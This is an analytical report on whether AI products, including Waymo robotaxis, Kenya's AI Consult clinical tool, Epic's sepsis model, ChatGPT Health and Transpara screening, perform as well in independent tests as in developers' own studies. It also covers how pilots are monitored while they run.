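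### Why injuries fell more than crashes

The institute found 14 injury crashes for Waymo, or 0.28 per million miles, compared with about 1.5 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 81% lower (range 68% to 89%), close to the company's own figure of 82%.

The agreement is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the two used different methods. Waymo counts any alleged injury, including minor complaints of pain, and raises the human figure to match. The institute removed robotaxi crashes that human drivers wouldn't have reported and left the human figure unchanged. Its rates for both robotaxis and humans are less than half of Waymo's, but the ratio of the robotaxi rate to the human rate is about the same. In seven of the institute's crashes, nobody knew whether anyone was injured. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%.

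The 68% figure for all crashes is lower partly because Waymo's cars can avoid causing a crash more easily than they can avoid being hit. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference. Many rear-end bumps happen at low speed. In 28 of Waymo's 64 crashes, its car was standing still, and such crashes add to the total but injure few people.

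Another reason is that robotaxis are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside. The engineer Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, expects robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis because they carry fewer people. A taxi always has a driver and has a passenger about half the time, so it carries an average of 1.5 people, compared with 0.5 for a robotaxi. Waymo still drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

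In the institute's data, empty cars appear to explain some of the injury result but not most of it. A known or possible injury occurred in 15 of 33 crashes involving occupied Waymo cars and 6 of 31 involving empty ones. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, the total number of crashes with a known or possible injury would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising the 14 known injury crashes by the same proportion would leave Waymo about 74% below human drivers.

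Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. This is a strong answer, because airbag crashes are down 82% too. The public benefits both when good driving prevents a crash and when an empty seat prevents an injury, but only the first is evidence of how well the car drives.

### What still depends on Waymo

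Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* calls the institute's study independent. The institute chose the method, judged the crashes and wrote the conclusions, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage data and the accounts of the crashes.

Waymo would have had to report about three times its true mileage for its cars to have crashed as often as human drivers. At the human rate, 64 crashes would take about 16 million miles, and Waymo reported 50 million. A smaller exaggeration is harder to rule out, but it would matter less. If the true mileage were 10% lower, the reduction in crashes would be 65% instead of 68%.

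*Where ADS Crashes Differ* checks robotaxi safety without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have. If robotaxis are especially good at avoiding one type of crash, that type should make up a smaller share of their total, however far they drive. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes, of which 100 involve a single vehicle, and robotaxis cut the total to 320 and the single-vehicle crashes to 15. The single-vehicle share falls from 10% to under 5%. The paper found that this approach and Waymo's gave results in the same direction for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The comparison can't show that robotaxis crash less overall, because the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

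The narratives are less reliable. Waymo writes its own, and nearly all the narratives in the federal file had something redacted. A phrase like "minor damage" can cover a scratch or a crushed door, and a company that always chose mild words would move some crashes from "maybe" to "no". Lying about an injury would be much riskier, because the other driver, the police or a lawyer may have a different account, and Cruise was penalized for misleading regulators.

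Waymo relies on an outside source, the police report, to identify serious-injury crashes. It counts a crash only if the police recorded somebody as killed or incapacitated, and marks it as "unknown" if the report it requested doesn't arrive in time. The total includes only about three serious crashes, so a few unknown ones could change the 95% figure noticeably.

Waymo deserves credit for making most of this checkable. Anyone can download its miles by area, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind its benchmarks. The San Francisco calculations above are possible only because it publishes figures for each city. Its competitors publish much less, so Waymo's record, which is the most convincing, is also the one people can examine most closely.

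The US car insurers that fund the institute would save on claims if robotaxis prevented crashes. But they earn most of their money from car owners, so they could also lose business if robotaxis became common. Neither interest clearly favours a particular result for Waymo, so the institute is a better judge than Waymo or a business partner would be.

### The RAVE checklist

All three groups also share a set of rules, the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It sets out how researchers should compare the crash records of automated vehicles and human drivers, including by matching the roads, places and vehicles on both sides and dealing openly with unreported crashes. The institute's researchers cited the checklist's advice to be conservative when they counted their "maybe" crashes against Waymo.

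Some of its advice is about presentation, such as reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one robotaxi company goes 1 million miles between crashes where human drivers go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where human drivers go 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further than human drivers, so they look equally good, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and the second has 50% fewer.

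John Scanlon of Waymo is the checklist's lead author. His 14 co-authors include Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute, Luigi Di Lillo, who was lead author of the Swiss Re study, and at least two more Waymo employees. So people behind all three sets of results helped write the checklist for judging them. Waymo also assessed its own 56.7-million-mile study against the checklist in an online appendix, and reports that the checklist is being turned into an international standard.

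This is less alarming than it may sound, because few people know the subject, the advice is mostly sensible, and some of it makes a company's job harder. But if the checklist misses something, all three studies may miss it too, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between three groups that had never worked together. A body with no tie to any robotaxi company should have the final say over the international version.

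### How many miles would a claim about deaths need?

The best-known sceptical account is *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg essay published six months before the institute's study. David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, interviewed several researchers who weren't convinced by Waymo's figures. Their strongest point is about deaths.

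Waymo had driven about 127 million miles at the time and had been involved in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that American drivers average around 80 million miles per death, which would make Waymo's record worse than theirs.

The institute's data, however, show that human drivers in Waymo's four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate they would have had 2.8 in 127 million miles, so Waymo's two would be slightly better than average. The local figure is fairer than the national one, which includes motorways, where there are fewer deaths per mile, and, unlike Waymo's total, doesn't count each vehicle in a fatal crash separately. But two crashes are too few to support either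 conclusion, because they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million.

How far Waymo would have to drive depends on how much safer its cars really are. The table shows the distance that would give researchers a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result, based on the local human rate.

| True rate of fatal crashes | Miles needed |
|---|---|
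| 80% below human drivers | About 330 million |
| 50% below | About 1.1 billion |
| 20% below | About 8 billion |

If the benchmark is one death per 80 million miles, the middle figure would be about 2 billion miles. Koopman also estimates that clear comparisons will be possible at about that distance.

Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo had no fatal crashes after its first two, average drivers would have two or fewer by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If its cars prevent deaths as well as they seem to prevent injuries, good evidence of this could arrive within a year or so, but a smaller benefit would take much longer to detect.

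Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw conclusions about deaths. Its page combines deaths with serious injuries, which Zipper criticised, and the company plans to report deaths separately later. Combining them is standard in road safety research and avoids a misleading result, since a car that killed people instead of seriously injuring them would look good if researchers counted only the injuries. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software reacts, but Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

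### Other roads and other companies

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that comparing Waymo with human drivers was "not apples to apples", because its cars had mostly kept to streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Analysts also noted that the cars only use urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo replies that its benchmark covers the same areas and leaves out motorways, which answers most of the objection but not all of it. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. About 20% of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for either group, so the studies can't fully correct for this difference. It matters most for deaths, which are more common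 at high speed, so the local fatality benchmark is probably too easy for Waymo to beat.

The results don't cover motorways, where Waymo has only recently begun to build up miles, or snow, which is rare in all five of its reported cities. Waymo was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver in July 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* is about how much weight an insurer should give an operator's past record when the operator moves to new conditions.

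**Software updates** raise a similar doubt. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that splitting the record into small pieces would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests every version before release. About 79% of its miles date from after January 2025, so the record is mostly recent, but an average over many versions can't rule out a fault in the latest one. Federal regulators have opened investigations into particular behaviours, such as driving past school buses, while the overall crash figures looked excellent.

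Zipper also warns that robotaxis could lead people to travel more by car. If they were 20% safer per mile but increased driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo responds on its page that driving would have to increase by over 80% to cancel out its benefit. That understates its case, because if its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replace before injuries went up.

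Waymo's results don't show that other companies' robotaxis are safe. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, saying that "these driverless cars" are safer "on a limited scale", and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other companies. Joseph Young, an institute spokesman, told Zipper that there wasn't enough data on Zoox or Tesla to draw any conclusion.

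Cruise is the only other company in the study with many driverless crashes, and its record looks worse than Waymo's where the two can be compared. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They thought a Cruise car was or may have been the main cause in 22% of its police-reportable driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise. It had 32 police-reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco, so it would have needed about 13 million driverless miles there to match the institute's human rate for the city.

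## Do medical AI tools look as good when outsiders test them?

Two studies of AI Consult in Kenya come close to a fair test. Different teams ran them in the first half of 2025, in the same chain of clinics and with nearly the same version of the tool. Penda Health, which built the tool, did the first study with OpenAI, which sells the model inside it. PATH sponsored the second. The first team announced fewer medical errors and the second announced no reduction in failed treatments, but their results are much more similar than those announcements suggest.

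AI Consult checks a patient's record while the clinician fills it in, but the clinician makes every decision. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and treat patients without a doctor present. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow gives optional advice, and red shows a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

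### The study by Penda and OpenAI

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had it with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 patient visits, but the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits.

The error figures come from far fewer visits. A panel of doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits and scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. In the main study period, which began on March 1, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%).

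Those figures leave out February, when clinicians were still getting used to the tool. Treatment errors were only 4% lower that month, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, told each of them how often they left a red warning unresolved, and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. Studying a tool after people have learned to use it is reasonable, but the 13% reduction reflects AI Consult combined with Penda's intensive coaching and feedback.

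The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% of visits with it. Yet when Penda phoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they weren't feeling better. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Still, most of the errors apparently didn't stop people from recovering.

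The doctors on the panel often disagreed. Two of them scored each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreement shouldn't favour the tool, because the panel rated the notes blind.

A bigger problem is that the panel saw only the notes. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who listens to a patient's chest but doesn't write it down will look careless to someone who reads only the note, even though the patient got the same care.

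Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, found this sort of gap when they tested similar AI advice in two Nigerian clinics. Doctors who read the notes afterwards preferred the treatment plans that health workers had revised with AI, but doctors who had seen the same patients in person found little or no improvement.

### The trial sponsored by PATH

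The second study enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinicians in Penda's 16 clinics between April 22 and July 16, 2025. The protocol, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), came out the month before enrollment began.

Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. A treatment failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialised care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Two doctors then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

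Agweyu and colleagues found treatment failure in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Reviewers who rated a sample of 2,000 visits preferred the notes written with the tool. The odds of a better rating with the tool were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes.

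The clinicians' behavior changed much less. The trial found no significant difference in how often they used antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, started treatment for high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist, though some of those groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which more than covered the model's cost of 4 cents.

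| | Penda and OpenAI | PATH trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 39,600 visits, with notes from 5,666 rated | 9,691 patients, with notes from 2,000 rated |
| Ratings of notes | 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of a better-rated treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
| Outcome for patients | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |
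| Share of patients with a known outcome | About 39% | About 99% |
| First result in the abstract | Fewer errors | No significant difference in treatment failure |

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

In the raw counts, patients seen with the tool had about 1.5 more treatment failures per 1,000. After adjustment, they had about five fewer per 1,000.

The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, and the published methods don't mention balancing the two groups within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the clinics where the tool was common also had sicker patients, the tool would look worse in the raw totals than it was.

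An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

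The trial's statistical model accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians by giving each one its own baseline failure rate, then estimating how much the tool changes the odds of failure from that baseline. It also keeps a few clinicians with many patients and unusual results from dominating the overall result.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or report each group's failures by clinic, so the uneven spread is only a plausible explanation. Their estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but some of that agreement comes from their model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The study by Penda and OpenAI largely avoided the uneven spread by dividing clinicians within each clinic, and adjustment barely changed its result for treatment errors (12.2% instead of 12.7%).

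The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but a result deserves less confidence when adjustment reverses its direction. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" and added that it wasn't significant. A reader would not guess from this that treatment had failed in slightly more patients with the tool than without it.

### How many patients would be enough?

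The researchers planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, because the tool prevented only about one treatment error in eight in the earlier study, and a tool with that effect is unlikely to halve treatment failures. The PATH team couldn't have known this when it planned the trial, because Penda and OpenAI didn't publish those results until July 2025.

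Agweyu and colleagues' result was imprecise mostly because they had assumed too large an effect. They partly blame having fewer failures than they expected, but the failure rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had planned for.

Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The usual formula shows where a number of that size comes from. If the event rates are p₁ without the tool and p₂ with it, the number of patients needed in each group is about

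7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects the 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% significance threshold. The formula squares the difference between the rates, so a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect half the difference. The table applies the formula and then makes the same allowances as the trial. It adds 50% to the number of patients because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, then raises the total to allow for 10% of patients dropping out.

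| Effect to detect | Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure halved | 2.0% | 1.0% | About 7,700 |
| Odds of treatment failure 23% lower | 2.0% | 1.5% | About 44,000 |
| Death or hospitalisation 30% lower | 0.37% | 0.26% | About 135,000 |

Mateen's figure is close to the one in the last row. It probably refers to deaths and hospitalisations, like the paper's own figure of more than 100,000. A trial of treatment failure could be much smaller, though still several times the size of this one. All three numbers hold only if a bigger trial recruits more clinicians as well as more patients, so Penda probably couldn't run one alone.

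The claim that AI Consult is safe also rests on too few cases. The abstract states that the tool "was safe", but only 31 of the analysed patients died or went to hospital, 14 with the tool and 17 without it. The 95% interval runs from 70% lower odds of these outcomes with the tool to 94% higher odds. Later in the paper, Agweyu and colleagues warn that the absence of a difference isn't evidence of equal safety. The more independent team also claimed more in its abstract than its data supported.

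### Who had a stake in each study

| | Penda and OpenAI | PATH trial |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 18, of whom 10 worked at Penda, seven at OpenAI and one for Nairobi County | 15, of whom three worked at Penda and the rest mainly at research institutes, universities and PATH |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| OpenAI's part | Paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, chose the raters and advised on the tool | Gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, with no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication |
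| Raters of the notes | 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya | Six family doctors registered in Kenya |

Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, the two trial authors with stock options in Penda, were also the lead authors on the first study. Both helped design the trial's methods, and Korom helped extract the patient data. Three authors from outside Penda planned and carried out the statistical analysis. According to the competing-interest statement, Penda chose OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered the credits and advice.

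That statement leaves out some stakes in the result. Mateen told NPR that he is working to introduce the tool around the world, so he presumably hoped it would do well. In January 2026, after the trial had ended but before its results appeared, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a joint $50 million programme to bring AI to clinics in Africa. Neither fact suggests that anyone changed a result, and the trial's disappointing main finding is some evidence that nobody did. The second team was more independent than the first, but it still had reasons to want AI Consult to succeed.

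### The evaluator or the outcome?

The two studies look different mostly because their abstracts lead with different outcomes. Both found better notes but no significant benefit to patients. The first team's estimate, 3.8% of patients not feeling better compared with 4.3%, is well within the range of effects that the PATH trial could not rule out.

Both OpenAI and the University of Birmingham publicized improvements in clinicians' work before the results for patients. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) announced that clinicians with the tool "made fewer errors" and gave the patient outcomes much further down. A year later, the university headlined its announcement of the PATH trial *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and reported in the line below that the trial found no significant difference for patients.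 The university had no product to sell, but several of its researchers had worked on the trial.

The choice of outcome is still tied to who ran the study, though. Penda and OpenAI chose errors in the notes as their primary outcome, and their abstract doesn't mention how patients felt. It reports that "all clinicians" in a survey said the tool had improved their care, but omits that only 36 of the 57 had replied. The PATH team's abstract reports treatment failure but not the finding that the notes were better.

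The first team has a good defence. It was right to treat the patient outcomes as exploratory, since only about 40% of patients gave answers. OpenAI also told readers about the PATH trial before its results were published. The second team's doctors confirmed that the tool led to better notes, so the first team's involvement doesn't seem to have distorted that finding.

The second trial may also have been a harder test, because it added no incentives for clinicians to follow the advice. Many clinicians in the comparison group had presumably already learned from the tool, since an earlier version of AI Consult had been available in all 16 clinics since 2024 and the trial began four days after the first study ended. In the first study, the share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were making fewer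 mistakes before receiving its advice. If the comparison group had picked up the same habits, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

Some benefits would hardly show up within 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool prompted her to check the heart of a four-month-old boy with a cold, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. A child like that could easily go home undiagnosed and not count as a treatment failure two weeks later. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to take the trial as proof that the tool does nothing.

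### Harms that the first studies missed

The two studies differ more in how much harm they recorded. Penda relied on its staff to report safety problems, and they filed 12 reports during the first study, including two deaths. The PATH trial's researchers phoned nearly every patient and recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, in about a quarter as many patients. That is roughly 11 times as many per patient as Penda's staff reported.

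The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, because Penda's reports include near misses while the trial counted every death and hospitalisation. The reviewers also concluded that AI Consult caused none of the 33. But the comparison suggests that a system that relies on complaints misses most serious events. Korom and colleagues' finding that the tool's advice "did not actively cause harm" therefore covers only the cases that somebody reported.

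The first version of AI Consult, which clinicians used by clicking a button, shows a similar gap. Penda's quality team checked 100 of the tool's responses in 2024 and rated none unsafe, though one visit had too little information to judge. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later had 30 Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 of the visits (7.8%).

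If the true rate of harmful advice was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 responses would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must therefore have used different standards or looked at different kinds of response. The doctors considered only 37 of the 115 cases major safety concerns. If Penda's team was looking only for problems that serious, it could have found none by chance, though the probability is only about 8%.

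The later review has weaknesses too. One doctor raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and when the researchers rechecked the major cases, many turned out to be judgement calls. Penda recruited the doctors, and three of its employees are among the authors. If anything, this makes the higher figure more convincing, because Penda had an interest in a low one.

It also showed that clinicians adopted the harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of the 115 cases (58%) but, by the researchers' estimate, acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. Penda's small audit could hardly have shown this. Follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice.

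### Epic's sepsis model

Penda's staff helped with every study of AI Consult. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model into its software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before outsiders published a large test of it. The best-known test came from one of Epic's customers.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it rated a patient who developed sepsis as higher risk than one who didn't. A coin flip would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, but the researchers got 0.63.

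At the alert threshold they tested, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight of them to find one case.

Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. But the choice of alert threshold can't explain the lower score, because that score covers every possible threshold. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis cases differently, which could explain some of the gap, but outsiders couldn't see enough of Epic's method to work out how much.

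The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Another Michigan study, published in 2024, suggested why the original model had looked better than it was. Its predictions were fairly good over a whole hospital stay, but little better than chance when the researchers counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which would make it of little use as a warning.

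A 2021 sepsis score is a clear example of a developer's performance figure falling when someone else tested the product, which hospitals had already been relying on for years. The case is old, so the score's failures are weak evidence about current AI models.

### ChatGPT Health and the limits of written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Mount Sinai health system in New York published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 medical cases and asked the chatbot how urgently each patient needed care. They varied details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a friend played down the symptoms, which produced 960 answers.

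Doctors had already agreed on the right level of urgency for each case. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of all the emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital.

OpenAI replied that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the test didn't reflect how people normally use the product. That objection is partly fair, because the test used fixed written cases, whereas real users can add details when asked. But real users may also leave out the most important symptom, which a doctor writing a case would include. The test could therefore have made the chatbot look either worse or better than it is in practice.

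The 960 answers are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from 16 versions of each case and only some of the cases were emergencies. A few difficult cases could account for much of the 52%. Outside researchers also have an interest in the result, since a dramatic failure attracts more attention than a product that works.

The test is a process measure, like the ratings of Penda's notes. It assessed advice on written cases without following any patients, so bad answers don't prove that anyone was hurt, just as better notes don't prove that patients benefited. But missing half the emergencies in a test is a much better reason for concern than good notes are for reassurance, because missing even one real emergency could kill someone. OpenAI is best placed to measure what happens in real conversations, so its reply would be more convincing with data.

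### A breast screening trial that supported the product

The Swedish MASAI trial shows that a product can do well in a large trial that its maker didn't run. Researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, Transpara, an AI product made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each scan for risk, and then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Swedish cancer charities and public bodies paid for the trial.

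Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed, and they tend to be more aggressive than those it finds. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

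That interval includes no difference, as AI Consult's did, but the Swedish researchers were testing whether screening with AI was at least about as good as screening without it. They had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the top of the interval is 18% higher, so the AI narrowly passed. Screening with AI also detected 81% of cancers, compared with 74% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Earlier results had shown that it cut the number of scan readings by 44%.

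The trial supports using Transpara to save radiologists' time without missing more cancers. It doesn't show that fewer women die, and some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. Lång has also advised Siemens Healthineers, which sells mammography machines, so even this team had an industry tie.

MASAI had 11 times as many participants as the PATH trial, so it could study an outcome less than a tenth as common as treatment failure. Sweden could run a trial that large because it already invites women for regular screening and records the cancers found later. Kenya's clinics have no equivalent system, so anyone testing whether AI Consult prevents deaths would have to pay for the follow-up as well as the trial.

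## Who watches a pilot while it is running?

Most of the studies above came out after the pilot had ended, too late to help anyone it had hurt. While a pilot runs, somebody has to notice harm early enough to act on it. Whether a monitor can do that depends on who sees the raw data, who judges how serious a problem is, who can stop the pilot, and who pays the monitor.

The table applies these tests to five arrangements. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US agency that investigates transport accidents, and Britain's inspectors are a newer equivalent for self-driving vehicles.

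| Monitor | Who sees the raw data | Who judges severity | Who can stop the pilot | Who pays the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring board, Kenyan AI Consult trial | The researchers, who report to the board | Independent reviewers | The sponsor, on the board's advice | Usually the sponsor |
| Utah's AI office, Doctronic pilot | Doctronic, which sends monthly reports | Doctronic's doctors, though the office can check | The office, at any time | The state |
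| NTSB | Its investigators, who can issue subpoenas | The NTSB | Other agencies, because the NTSB can only recommend | The federal government |
| Britain's inspectors | The inspectors, who have legal powers to demand it | The inspectors | The Transport Secretary | The British government |
| Auditor hired by the company | The company, which decides what to show | The auditor | The company | The company |

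### The monitoring board in Kenya

A data and safety monitoring board is a small group of outside experts, usually doctors and at least one statistician. During the trial it sees the results for each treatment group, which the researchers normally don't see until the end. It can then recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

Comparing a trial's groups can reveal harm that nobody would notice case by case. In December 2006, the board monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The trial had about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease, so few of those deaths would have looked suspicious individually. Pfizer stopped the trial almost immediately, although it had reportedly spent about $800 million on the drug.

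In the PATH-sponsored trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had to report serious adverse events within 48 hours. The monitoring board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

The 48-hour rule was probably more useful protection than the review of the first 1,000 patients. At the rate seen in the whole trial, those patients would have had only three or four serious events, far too few to compare the groups. The trial also enrolled about 113 patients a day and followed each for 14 days, so if enrolment was steady and didn't pause for the review, about 2,600 patients had joined by the time the first 1,000 finished.

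The trial also had a panel of experts rate 1,000 of the AI's responses that came with a red warning. The panel judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were clearly so. This kind of check can find bad advice before it hurts anyone.

A monitoring board isn't completely independent, since the sponsor usually appoints and pays its members. It also depends on the data the researchers collect. The Kenyan board was in a good position to monitor its pilot because research assistants phoned nearly every patient.

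### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Doctronic is an American company with a free health chatbot and a network of doctors who see patients by video for $39. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and the service launched in January 2026. The arrangement is a regulatory sandbox, in which the state suspends certain rules for a company during a supervised trial.

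The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI, for 12 months, to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The state promises not to enforce certain laws on licensing and professional conduct against the company if it follows the safety rules. Patients keep their right to sue.

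A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent version, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If everything fits the guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The AI is not allowed to change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

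The list has about 190 drugs, including blood thinners, antidepressants and treatments for heart failure. The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor checks every one afterwards.
3. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

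The first phase is too small to show that the system is safe. If 250 patients go through without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. (Statisticians get this upper limit by dividing three by the number of patients.) The list also has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients works out to an average of little more than one per drug.

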